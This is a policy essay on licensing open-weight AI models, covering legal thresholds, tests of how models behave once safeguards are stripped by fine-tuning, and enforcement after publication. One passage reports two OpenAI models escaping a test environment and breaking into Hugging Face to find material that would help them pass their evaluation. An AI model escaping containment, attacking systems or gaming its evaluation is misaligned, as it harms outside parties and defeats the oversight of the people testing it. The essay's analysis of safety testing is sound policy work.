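Fine-tuning takes almost no compute, yet it can change what a model will do. Training the 27-billion-weight model on another ten million tokens takes 1.6 × 10^18 operations, less than a millionth of the original total. A compute threshold low enough to cover this would be impractical because it would also cover student projects.

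The Lyptus tests of GPT-5.3-Codex showed that longer inference adds capability without further training. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), the AI Act and the revoked US reporting order both base their thresholds on training compute and impose no duty related to inference.

The same fixed threshold can also cover too many models, because as developers buy more chips, models that are no longer exceptional cross 10^25. In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models would probably cross it within months and that the Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had asked for one. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a recommendation to raise the threshold to 10^26 and review it periodically.

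*The Closing Window* concludes the opposite, that thresholds must fall as training becomes more efficient. The two recommendations serve different purposes. A threshold meant to identify the few most advanced models has to rise with the frontier, while one meant to contain a particular dangerous skill has to fall as models need less compute to acquire it. A license for open weights is usually meant to contain dangerous skills, so it would be a mistake to copy the EU's threshold or its upward direction.

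Experts disagree widely on where to set the threshold. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI, four of which name thresholds. Their thresholds for prohibiting a training run range from 10^24 to 10^27. The strictest proposal would make the 27-billion-weight model illegal, while two of the others would not require its developer to accept monitoring.

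### Capability lines

A capability line avoids these problems because it measures what the license is supposed to control. It covers an efficient model with a dangerous skill, however little compute the model took, and exempts a large but harmless one. But someone has to test a model before anyone knows whether the rule covers it. If developers must run the tests themselves, even the majority whose models are harmless have to pay to prove that they are exempt. If testing is optional, a careless developer can publish the weights untested and later say it had no reason to suspect the model was dangerous.

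The choice of test also determines which models need approval. If the line had been set at the level of a five-month-old frontier model, DeepSeek V4 Pro would have needed approval based on its developer's benchmarks but not based on CAISI's. Developers usually want high scores, but a licensing requirement would give some of them a reason to score just below the line, for example by leaving certain material out of the training data and letting users add it later.

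The AI Act shows how hard it is to turn a capability line into a workable rule. Legally, its strictest duties depend on "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The 10^25 compute threshold only creates a presumption that a model has them. The Commission may specify benchmarks to measure them directly, but its 2025 guidelines still treated compute as the only working trigger for notification. An internal note from early 2026 listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities and postponed work on the criteria for systemic risk, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026).

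The Act's definition would also work poorly for licensing open-weight models because, according to the European Commission, "high-impact" does not refer to a fixed level and will change as capabilities increase. An open-weight model that can carry out a serious cyberattack remains just as dangerous after closed models get better at it. Open-weight models typically gain a skill months after the most advanced models do, so a relative definition could exempt many of them just as the skill becomes available to everyone. A licensing law would need a fixed threshold for each danger, such as completing a specified attack without human help.

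### Size and spending lines

Lines based on the developer's finances are the easiest to apply, because companies already keep accounts. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act has used two such lines. The version the legislature passed in 2025 covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of compute to train, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The final version dropped the spending test for models and adopted California's definitions. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*.

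A spending threshold has the same weakness as a compute threshold, since better methods reduce training costs and cheaper chips reduce them further. If an hour on an H100 costs $2 to $4, the 27-billion-weight model's 3.3 million chip-hours would cost roughly $7 million to $13 million. The $100 million threshold that New York first chose would cover the training of at least seven such models.

The original act partly addressed this problem. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* mentions a second, much lower threshold of $5 million in compute costs for models distilled from a frontier model. The 27-billion-weight model would have crossed that threshold if its developer had trained it on a frontier model's answers. This was the only provision among these laws aimed directly at how small models become strong. The 2026 text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE)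 Act* repealed the earlier article and replaced it with one that follows California's definition of a covered model, so the distillation rule appears to be gone.

Revenue is even less informative about an open-weight model than spending is, since it is unrelated to how many people download the file. New York's change made it easier to comply with the law in two states at once, but it moved the line further from the models that are hardest to control after release.

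### Three models under the EU's AI Act

Three examples show how the lines work together. The first is an open-weight model the size of Kimi K3, with an estimated 2.2 × 10^25 operations. The second is the 27-billion-weight model, which runs on a good laptop when compressed. Its developer publishes it under Apache 2.0. The third is a copy of that model. A private person has fine-tuned it on ten million tokens to remove the safeguards and then uploaded it to Hugging Face.

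The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* reports that the amendments that came into force in July 2026 left these duties in place. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that the European Commission has been able to investigate and fine developers since 2 August. The Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose if training it took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The first two examples qualify. The duties fall on the provider, which is the developer that places the model on the EU market. Uploading a model to a public repository counts as placing it on the market, and the site that hosts the file does not become the provider.

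**The very large model** took more than 10^25 operations to train, so the Act presumes that it poses systemic risk. Its developer has to notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. The developer can argue that the model is not among the most advanced, but the duties continue while the Commission decides. The developer can't escape the classification by pointing to safeguards, which is sensible for open weights because users can remove the safeguards. Meta's Llama 3 405B, an older open-weight model, is in the same position. Austria's regulator estimates that it took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, according to Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*.

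**The laptop model** is below 10^25 and can use the Act's open-source exemption, which has three main conditions:

- The copyright license must let anyone access, use, modify and redistribute the model.
- The developer must not charge for the model, directly or indirectly. Making people watch advertisements on the only site that hosts it counts as charging.
- The weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model must be public.

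Developers that meet these conditions don't have to write technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model, and those outside the EU don't need a representative there. They all still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. Apache 2.0 meets the first condition, but Llama's terms don't because they restrict use above a certain number of users. Developers may include proportionate safety restrictions and verify users' identities. Apertus, for example, uses Apache 2.0 and has a download page that records each user's agreement to an acceptable-use policy. But if such a page collects personal data for any purpose other than security, the Commission treats that as a form of payment.

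The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, so the developer of the very large model cannot use it. The laptop model is below the 10^25 threshold, but the Commission could still remove its exemption by designating it as a model with systemic risk because of its capabilities or impact. This power is the Act's only real way to deal with a small model that has a dangerous skill. However, the Commission would first have to learn of the skill, and by then the weights would probably be public.

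**The altered copy** almost certainly creates no duties. A person who modifies someone else's model becomes its provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. For the laptop model, a third is 1.9 × 10^24 operations, enough to train it on 12 trillion more tokens. That would take one A100 chip about 410 years at the speed the Commission assumes in its examples. Fine-tuning the model on ten million tokens would take the same chip three hours.

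If the modifier can't find out or estimate how much compute the original took, the limit for a model of this kind drops to a third of 10^23 floating-point operations, which would still take the chip about seven years. Someone who only quantizes the model does no training. The private person probably falls outside the Act for a second reason, since it covers only models supplied in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays.

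The one-third rule protects ordinary businesses. In The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, a Commission spokesperson says that many European companies modify existing models and should not take on every duty for a small change. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances. But the rule uses compute to measure the size of a change, and this fails for safeguards because removing them may be the most consequential change anyone makes to a model and also one of those needing the least compute.

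The guidelines justify the one-third rule partly by saying that the original developer can't reasonably foresee how larger modifications would change the risk. That suggests the developer of the very large model should anticipate smaller modifications, including the removal of safeguards, in its own risk assessment. The laptop model's developer has no duty to make such an assessment, so nobody has to examine the risk of the altered copy.

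### The same models under US state laws

The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), known as SB 53, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the act applies to developers that "trained or initiated the training" of such a model and requires them to disclose information and report safety incidents. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have further duties, including publishing a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

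New York's final act draws the same lines. The governor signed it on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. It covers frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state, but only large developers have to publish safety protocols.

The very large model's 2.2 × 10^25 operations are less than a quarter of the states' threshold. It would have needed about 160 trillion training tokens, or much more training of other kinds, to cross that threshold. An open-weight model could therefore come close to the leading closed models without either state regulating it. If it did cross the threshold, its developer would have only the lighter duties until the developer's annual revenue passed $500 million.

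The laptop model is further below the threshold, regardless of its developer's size. Google, for instance, may be a large frontier developer because of its Gemini models, but that would not make a small Gemma model a frontier model. The person who posts the altered copy has not trained a frontier model either.

| | Very large open-weight model (2.2 × 10^25) | Laptop model (5.8 × 10^24) | Altered copy posted by an individual |
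|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Covered, with systemic-risk duties and no open-source exemption | Covered, but with only a copyright policy and training-data summary if the exemption applies | Not covered unless the change used more than a third of the original compute |
| California's SB 53 | Not covered; above 10^26 it would be, with more duties if revenue exceeds $500 million | Not covered | Not covered |
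| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Same as California | Not covered | Not covered |
| Approval needed before release | No | No | No |

Whether Illinois' SB 315 would cover each of the three examples depends on how much compute it sets as the threshold for a frontier model and how large a developer must be before the main duties apply. With California's thresholds for both, it would cover none of them.

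### Building a line for a license

A license modeled on these laws would miss the laptop model and every altered copy of it. Lowering the compute threshold would cover the laptop model, but also many harmless ones. A better approach is to use compute to decide which models need a test, and capability to decide which need approval.

A developer whose model crossed a low compute line would notify the regulator before publication and submit the model for a short screening test. Most models would pass and need nothing further. The few with a specified dangerous skill would need permission. The developer's size would affect only the fee, so a startup could get the same test as Google for a lower fee. The state would still have to run many tests, which is the difficulty with capability lines, but a developer would know in advance whether it had to take one.

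The rule should also cover distilled models. New York's abandoned provision offers a starting point, although a $5 million threshold would exclude models distilled for less and become easier to avoid as costs fall. It might be simpler to require a screening test for any model trained substantially on the answers of a model that needed approval. Developers could hide this training, and it would be difficult to prove from the weights alone, so the requirement would mainly bind honest companies.

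The EU is probably right not to regulate everyone who fine-tunes a model. The original model's test would instead have to cover the cheap modifications people are likely to make, because only before release is there both a developer to hold responsible and a file that hasn't been published.

The remaining choice is how low to set the compute threshold. A threshold of 10^24 would cover the 27-billion-weight model but miss the smaller Apertus and a model like Gemma 4 26B A4B. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, the threshold would have to drop to 1.7 × 10^23 after one year to keep covering the same capabilities. At that level, it would cover most of the models that the EU considers general-purpose, and screening them would take far more staff than the American testing center has.

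Eventually the line would become useless. *The Closing Window* describes an end point at which a single consumer graphics card is enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. One A100, an older data-center chip, can do about 4.7 × 10^21 operations in a year at the Commission's assumed speed. If a capability takes 10^25 operations today, one A100 could achieve it with a year of computing in about seven years if requirements fall threefold annually, four years at sixfold and two at sixtyfold. These estimates extrapolate trends that may not last, and the chip's memory could be too small. Still, a law with a compute line should include a procedure for changing the number and a date for reviewing whether compute remains a useful measure.

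## Testing a model and deciding whether its weights may be published

A screening test before publication of an open-weight model is useful only if it shows the regulator what the weights can do after someone else has changed them. Testers can examine a closed model together with its safeguards, such as filters on questions and answers and staff who watch for abuse, but a downloaded file comes with none of these.

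### Testing the version an attacker would use

People can remove an open-weight model's safeguards by training it further or altering it in other ways. The Financial Times and the safety group Alice confirmed this in May 2026 with models from Meta and Google, according to The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026).

Checking whether a model refuses dangerous requests is therefore a poor test. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, published in August 2025, scored zero on a set of written questions about the stages of creating a biological threat because it refused to answer. A version that OpenAI had trained further, and never released, answered the same questions and scored above the company's estimate for human experts, which was about 20%.

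OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) concludes that testing should cover "a reasonable range of ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model". To define "reasonable", a regulator would mainly have to decide how much further training the testers may do, which tools they may connect to the model, and how many attempts it gets at each task. These choices depend on the attacker's assumed budget. A sensible upper limit for that budget is the cost of building a similar model from scratch, because anyone who can afford that doesn't need the published weights.

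### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b in this way before publishing it. The researchers imagined an attacker with technical expertise, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. In that role, they used OpenAI's own training methods to remove the model's refusals and then to make it as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they trained it on specialist material and taught it to use a web browser better. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 hacking exercises.

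The researchers compared the results with those of three open-weight models and OpenAI's closed model o3. They also compared them with OpenAI's "High" capability level, which in biology means meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below that level.

Removing the refusals did not make the model less capable. In biology, the altered model scored one point higher than o3 on a test of practical knowledge but lower on OpenAI's other tests. It was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. It was generally the strongest of the open-weight models, but on most tests at least one of the others already came close to the unaltered gpt-oss. In its own tests, the nonprofit SecureBio found that the altered model performed about as well as o3 and three to five points better than a Chinese open-weight model with web access.

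In cyber, the extra training hardly helped. The altered model scored below o3 on every test and, like o3, completed none of the simulated network attacks without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts at each professional-level exercise to solve three quarters of them. It mostly failed for general reasons, such as managing its time badly or giving up on a promising approach. OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that gpt-oss did not reach the High level in either field, and the company published the weights.

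Wallace and colleagues did not give the other open-weight models the same extra training, which makes gpt-oss look like a bigger advance than it was. But their training data was limited and their tools were simple, so a determined attacker might get more out of gpt-oss than they did. OpenAI was also evaluating its own model.

The conclusion applied only to the models of mid-2025. None of the models Wallace and colleagues evaluated came near the High level in cyber, but a year later Kimi K3 completed AISI's simulated attack on a company network in one run out of ten. The method is still useful, but it is expensive. A state testing center would need engineers who can train models, enough chips to train them, and a set of test questions. It would make sense to reserve the full worst-case test for the few models flagged by a cheap screening test.

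### Safeguards that survive further training

A developer could make publication safer by building a model that stays harmless after alteration. Most attempts add the safeguard late, when the model already has the dangerous knowledge. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, report that several hundred steps of further training, or fewer, consistently undo such safeguards. (In each step, the training program adjusts the weights once, using a small batch of examples.)

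A team from the research group EleutherAI and AISI tried to keep the model from learning sensitive biological material. They flagged training documents containing at least two terms from a list of sensitive biological words. The stricter version of the filter removed all of these documents, about 8% of the main training data. In the milder version, used for the last part of training, a small classifier model checked the flagged documents and restored those it judged harmless. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

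They then trained several models with 6.9 billion weights, some on filtered data and one on unfiltered data, and compared how well the models answered questions on topics related to biological weapons. Always picking the longest of the four answers gave a score of 46% on the standard multiple-choice test, so they removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a harder version that did not show the options together.

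On the harder version, the filtered models did about as well as random guessing, with no measurable loss in other subjects. The protection held up through 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of relevant biology text, more than ten times what earlier safeguards had withstood. Training on harmless text didn't weaken it either, although the same training quickly undid a leading late-added safeguard. Ordinary businesses fine-tune models all the time and could remove a fragile safeguard by accident.

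This protection is limited because a filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone supplies, for instance through a search tool. A late-stage safeguard helped against this, but no defense that O'Brien and colleagues tried withstood further training combined with supplied text. They point out that a person with such a search tool could read the text without the model. Their models were also small, had not been trained as chat assistants, and were tested on questions that only stood in for truly dangerous knowledge.

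Resisting 300 million tokens is less protection than it may sound. The longest attack took 17 hours on two data-center chips, which a student could afford to rent. O'Brien and colleagues think good training material would be harder to get than computing time. The developers of the biology data used in the attack reported spending over $200,000 on the data and its accompanying tests. That cost would deter many individuals, but not a government.

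Partial filtering may have very little effect. OpenAI roughly halved several biology datasets before training gpt-oss, yet the model's biology scores were about what its general ability would predict. A regulator should therefore ask for the results of an alteration test, since a developer could say it filtered the data after removing very little. Kawin Ethayarajh of the University of Chicago raised a different concern in The Irish Times, that a model without this knowledge could fail to recognize malicious use.

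Filtering also deprives vaccine researchers and other legitimate users of the knowledge. A developer could train a separate model for them, but each version would need its own training run. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs less computation, which researchers from the company AE Studio developed with Anthropic. They add small modules to each layer of the model, one for each sensitive subject. When the training data is about virology, the program always adjusts the virology module but adjusts the shared weights only some of the time, so much of what the model learns about virology collects in the module. The developer can delete the module before publishing the weights and keep the complete model for approved users.

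To measure how much knowledge disappears, they ask how much training an ordinary model would need to predict text on the subject equally well:

*compute ratio = training needed to match the modified model ÷ full training of the ordinary model*

A ratio of 1 means that the modified model has lost no ability, and 0.6 means that it performs only as well as an ordinary model that has completed 60% of its training. The main experiment used an 800-million-weight model with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and an uncommon programming language. Deleting modules worked about as well as filtering the data, and producing five versions of the model took a fifth as much training. When only half of the training data carried subject labels, deletion was clearly better: the ratio on the removed subjects was 0.60 after deletion and 0.85 after filtering. This result may matter most in practice,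 because nobody can label trillions of tokens perfectly.

The removal became more effective as the models grew from 50 million to 5 billion weights. But the largest model was less than a fifth the size of Qwen3.8-27B, and Roland and colleagues trained only one model at each of the two largest sizes. They tested resistance with about half a million tokens of further training, 1/600 of the amount O'Brien and colleagues used. They expect a better-equipped attacker to recover some of the knowledge, and they do not know whether the separation lasts through the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

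Both methods look more promising for biology than for cybersecurity. Dangerous biological knowledge comes from a fairly small body of specialist text, while breaking into software takes mostly the same skills as writing it. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that it may be impossible to separate capabilities that overlap this much.

### What a release adds to existing risk

A high score on a dangerous task isn't enough to justify refusing permission, because people may already be able to do the same thing by other means. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed judging releases by their marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what people could already do without it. Their procedure has six steps:

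1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Establish how large the risk is without open models.
3. List the existing defenses.
4. Gather evidence of what open models add, given those means and defenses.
5. Ask how easily defenders could respond to the addition.
6. State the assumptions and what remains uncertain.

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues compared seven earlier analyses of misuse with this list and found that most had skipped at least one step. They stressed that these analyses had failed to show an added risk but were not necessarily wrong. The procedure doesn't always favor publication. For fake sexual images of real people, they found that open image models had added a serious risk and already caused documented harm.

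**Cyber.** In 2024 they knew of no evidence that malicious users had automated the search for software flaws with open models. Open models have since become good at it, so a new release has to be judged on current tests. One example is Kimi K3 in July 2026, with a small criminal group trying to break into a company's network as the threat. Such a group already had free hacking tools, closed models whose safeguards sometimes fail, and the open-weight GLM-5.2. In tests by AISI and CAISI, Kimi K3 got further than GLM-5.2 through a simulated company network, so it increased what the group could do against networks like that one. The tests on Chrome showed no measurable increase.

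Many real companies, unlike the simulated one, have several layers of protection. They can also use the new model to find their own weak points, if they have the time and staff. The added risk seems real but limited, and much of it falls on organizations that are slow to fix their software. Comparing scores can also miss part of the risk, because a model that is no more capable than its predecessor still helps attackers if it costs far less to run or fits on a laptop.

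**Biology.** *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience spent eight weeks working in a real laboratory. About half were randomly assigned to have access to the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and the rest had only the internet. Participants used a harmless virus to work on five tasks that together resemble producing a virus from its genetic sequence. They had no instructor or written protocol.

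Of the participants with AI models, 5.2% completed the three central tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without. The difference is one person and could easily be chance. The easiest of the central tasks was growing cells, at which 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without. Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants with AI also tended to get further through each procedure. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

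Experts and forecasters had expected 27% of the AI group and 12% of the other group to finish the central tasks. The benefit was far smaller than people had expected from the models' scores on written biology tests. But so few people finished that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting even a doubling of the odds of success. The lack of a significant difference is therefore weak evidence of safety.

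The trial used closed models with their safety classifiers switched off, which makes them reasonable stand-ins for a strong open-weight model without safeguards. The models dated from mid-2025, and there appears to be no comparable published trial of newer ones. By April 2026, open-weight models had caught up with GPT-5, the newest OpenAI model in the trial, on Epoch AI's general index. The trial therefore gives a rough idea of what people can already download, but is much less useful to a regulator assessing the next release. A real attacker would also have to obtain materials and set up a laboratory, which the participants did not have to do.

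If regulators judge each release only by its marginal risk, small increases can add up to a large one. Suppose a regulator approves any model that raises the success rate on a dangerous task by no more than three percentage points over the best open-weight model available. Ten such approvals can raise the rate from 20% to 50%. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and recommend weighing absolute risk as well. A regulator could do so by also comparing each new model with a fixed reference, such as the open-weight models that existed when the law took effect.

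### The dispute of July 2026

Kimi K3 turned these questions into a public argument. On 24 July, while US officials were considering action against Chinese open-weight models, a group of technology companies published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026), a letter opposing restrictions. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counts 235 signatories, including Nvidia and Amazon. Google and OpenAI first abstained but later signed, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. Anthropic did not sign.

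The letter makes four main claims for open weights. Startups, universities and public bodies can build on advanced models without training their own or paying frontier prices for every task. Competition among model developers and among chip and cloud suppliers lowers costs. Customers control their own data and don't depend on one supplier. Defenders get models comparable to those that attackers use, and many researchers can look for faults. The signatories concede that developers lose control of weights once they release them and that modified versions are hard to trace.

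Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues support several of these claims, with qualifications. Researchers need the weights for some research on how models work, and they cannot repeat an experiment on a closed model after the company retires it. But some research also needs the training data, which most developers of open-weight models keep private. Open models can increase competition among the companies that build on them, but are unlikely to do much to increase the small number of companies that make advanced chips.

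Dario Amodei replied three days later in a post published by Anthropic. He wrote that the company had never advocated banning open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He accepted the arguments about access, competition and control, but not the claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He considered the opposite at least as likely. His main example was biology, where a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while producing and distributing a defense would take years. He proposed mandatory tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and said the tests would have to be global to be effective.

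Both sides have a commercial interest in the outcome. Critics accused Anthropic of protecting its closed models from cheaper competition, while many of the letter's signatories sell chips, cloud services or products built on open weights. OpenAI was reportedly still lobbying against open weights after signing the letter, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance*.

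The two positions are closer than the argument suggested, since neither side wants a ban and the letter supports rigorous evaluation. They differ most over timing. The letter would tie protections to "real and demonstrated harms". That can work for a product its maker can recall, but published weights can't be recalled, so by the time a model's harm is demonstrated, it is too late to prevent it. Amodei's approach avoids this problem, although his post doesn't specify which test result should stop a release. Tests also can't fully settle the disagreement about attackers and defenders, because they measure what a model can do, and the balance also depends on how quickly each group puts it to use.

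An attack in the same month gave the letter's supporters their best example. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, looking for information that would help them pass their evaluation. According to SC Media, Hugging Face had to analyze more than 17,000 of the attackers' actions. It first tried closed models, but the work involved submitting real attack commands. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the providers' safeguards blocked these requests because they could not tell a defender from an attacker. The company then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines, which kept stolen passwords and other sensitive data in-house, and finished in hours what would usually take days.

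The case is good evidence that defenders benefit from having an open-weight model ready before an attack. It is weaker evidence for publishing ever stronger models, because GLM-5.2 was already available and was good enough for the job, even though it was less capable than the best models. Providers of closed models could also fix much of the problem by giving verified security teams access with fewer restrictions, though that would not keep the data in-house.

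Closed models have the advantage that their developers can monitor how people use them. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes how Anthropic found people using Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, then banned and reported the accounts. Anthropic could do this because Claude runs on systems it oversees, whereas nobody would have seen the same conversations on a private machine.

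### Approval, staged release, delay or refusal

Some companies already make these decisions privately. A person close to Meta told the Financial Times that the company doesn't publish models it considers a "catastrophic" risk unless it finds ways to reduce that risk enough. Google says its open models go through rigorous safety evaluations before launch. A license would replace the company's judgment with a public one, so the grounds for each decision would have to be clear in advance.

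| Decision | Grounds | Cost if the decision is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | The altered model stays clearly below the danger level, or adds little to what people can already obtain | People can misuse the model for as long as copies exist |
| Staged release | The model is dangerous, but defenders can use early access to close the gap | Defenders gain little and everyone else waits, or the weights leak during the early stage |
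| Delay | A specific test or defense is unfinished and has an expected completion date | Users lose months of benefits, and a similar model may come out elsewhere |
| Refusal | The altered model adds substantially to a risk of mass harm, defenses would take years, and no safeguard survives the tests | Researchers, businesses and defenders lose a useful model |

Approval should depend on the altered model's test results, with a margin for uncertainty that grows with the possible harm. For a threat that could kill thousands, the regulator should look at the upper end of the plausible range. In the laboratory trial, that would mean asking whether a 2.6-fold increase in a novice's chances is acceptable, not only a 1.4-fold increase. For ordinary cybercrime, the best estimate is probably enough.

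If an equally capable open-weight model is already public, refusing the new one protects hardly anyone. The regulator should still check whether the new model is cheaper, smaller or easier to alter. It must also compare the new model with one that attackers can actually get, including models from abroad.

**Staged release** works better for cyber risks than for biological ones. Operators of hospitals or power grids can use a few months of early access to find and repair flaws, so the model is less dangerous to them once it is published. The developer should provide this access through its own service and keep the weights, because weights sent to a hundred partners are likely to leak. The developer could also start by publishing a version without the dangerous modules, if Roland and colleagues' method proves durable in large models.

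A delay in publishing the weights should have an end date and a stated purpose, such as finishing a worst-case test or repairing particular flaws. How long it remains useful depends on when other developers are likely to publish similar models. If one is likely to do so within four months, a year's delay gives defenders only four months of extra time.

Refusal is easiest to justify in biology because, as Amodei argues, a company can repair software in days or weeks, but nobody can vaccinate a population that quickly. The evidence from mid-2025 would not have supported refusing a model for this reason. A trial in which novices with an altered model clearly outperformed those without it at the hardest tasks would be a much stronger reason to refuse.

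A simple calculation helps to compare the two kinds of error. The expected cost of publishing is:

*added chance of the harm × size of the harm*

Suppose, for illustration, that a release adds a one-in-a-thousand chance of an attack costing $100 billion. The expected cost is $100 million. If publication is worth $20 million a month more to users than their best alternative, removing the whole risk would justify a delay of up to five months, and removing half would justify up to two and a half. The added chance is the hardest number to find, because capability tests give only part of it. It also depends on how many people would try, how many would fail for other reasons and how well the defenses work.

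The two errors also differ in how easily a government can correct them. It can reverse a mistaken refusal by approving the model later, but some of the loss is permanent, because by then developers may have moved abroad and customers may have switched to foreign models. Hedlin (2026) warns in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that the United States could cede the worldwide open-weight market to China unless it makes safer open-weight models a national priority. After a mistaken approval, the government can limit the damage but can't recover the downloaded copies.

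This difference is a good reason for caution when the possible harm is very large, but it can also make a regulator too cautious in ordinary cases. A mistaken approval may lead to a widely reported attack, while few people notice the research or cheaper services that a mistaken refusal prevented. A licensing law could counter this by requiring written reasons for every refusal and a new decision after, say, six months. The regulator would then have to retest the model against the open-weight models and defenses available by then.

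## Enforcing a rule once the weights are public

A regulator that refuses permission may still find the model online, because the developer ignored the refusal or somebody stole the file. It may also approve a model and later regret it. In either case, the state has to enforce any restriction through the people and companies that handle the file after publication.

### From the developer to the private machine

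dri.es' *Responsibility follows control*, an essay by the founder of the web publishing software Drupal, argues that everyone who handles a model should answer for the decisions they control. The table applies this idea to an open-weight model.

| Who | What a license or order could require | What they can see | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Tests, permission before release, security for unpublished weights | Training, test results, early copies | Every copy downloaded after release |
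| Hosting site | Proof of permission, uploaders' identities, removal of files | Files, accounts, downloads | Existing copies, file-sharing networks |
| Cloud company that rents out machines | Customers' identities, closure of accounts | Who pays, for which chips and for how long | Other clouds, private hardware |
| Company that runs the model for customers | Filters, monitoring, reports of misuse | Questions and answers | Customers who move to their own copy |
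| Application maker | Limits on tools, human approval, logs | What its product does, if the product reports back | Users who load the weights into another program |
| User | A permit to possess or use the model | Everything | Depends on what the state can search |

A hosting site can do the most to stop casual copying. It could refuse any model above the licensing line that lacks a permit number, record who uploaded each file and remove a banned model within hours. Its staff couldn't check every upload, though. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites a count of more than two million public models on Hugging Face by 2025, and spending ten minutes on each would take about 170 people working full-time for a year.

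Automatic checks are harder for weights than for films or photographs. The simplest method compares a file's cryptographic fingerprint with a list of banned ones, but changing a single weight produces a completely different fingerprint, and quantization changes nearly every weight. A site could instead compare the weights themselves, because fine-tuning usually changes each one only slightly and the altered copy closely resembles the original. This works only if the site can read the file, and an uploader can encrypt it and share the password elsewhere.

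US and EU law would allow a duty to remove weights more easily than a duty to search for them. Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act shields sites from most civil claims over what users upload, but not from federal criminal law. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a host that learns of illegal content must act quickly or risk liability, but governments may not order it to monitor everything it stores. Neither rule helps enforcement until another law makes the particular weights illegal.

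Removing copies of a file does little to stop people who are looking for it, as the leak of Meta's first Llama model showed in 2023. Meta gave the weights only to approved researchers, but within about a week someone had posted them on a file-sharing network. Meta's takedown requests removed only some of the copies. Meta published the next version openly that July.

Cloud companies matter most for models too large to run at home. A company that only rents out machines knows its customer but usually not which model the customer runs, and finding out would mean inspecting private data. A company that runs the model itself and sells access receives all requests, so it can filter them and ban users much as the developer of a closed model can. Most users of a model as large as Kimi K3 probably depend on one of these two kinds of company. A license for companies that sell access could restore many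 of the safeguards that publication removes, at least for customers who stay with them.

An application maker decides which data and tools a model can reach and whether a person has to approve its actions. These limits can prevent a lot of accidental harm. But someone who wants to do harm can avoid them by using a general-purpose program such as Ollama or LM Studio to load almost any open-weight model on a private computer.

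When a model fits on a laptop, the user needs neither kind of cloud company to run it. The application maker supplies a general-purpose program and never learns what people load into it. The hosting site is involved only for the minutes or hours of the download, or not at all if the user gets the file from a friend, and after that only the user is left.

### What policing users would take

The state could try to monitor downloads. At 4 bits per weight, Qwen3.8-27B is a file of about 15 GB, smaller than many video games. An internet provider can usually see that a customer connected to Hugging Face but not which file they downloaded, and many students and programmers use the site every day. To identify the file, the state would have to get records from the site or break the connection's encryption, and neither method would detect copies shared on a memory stick.

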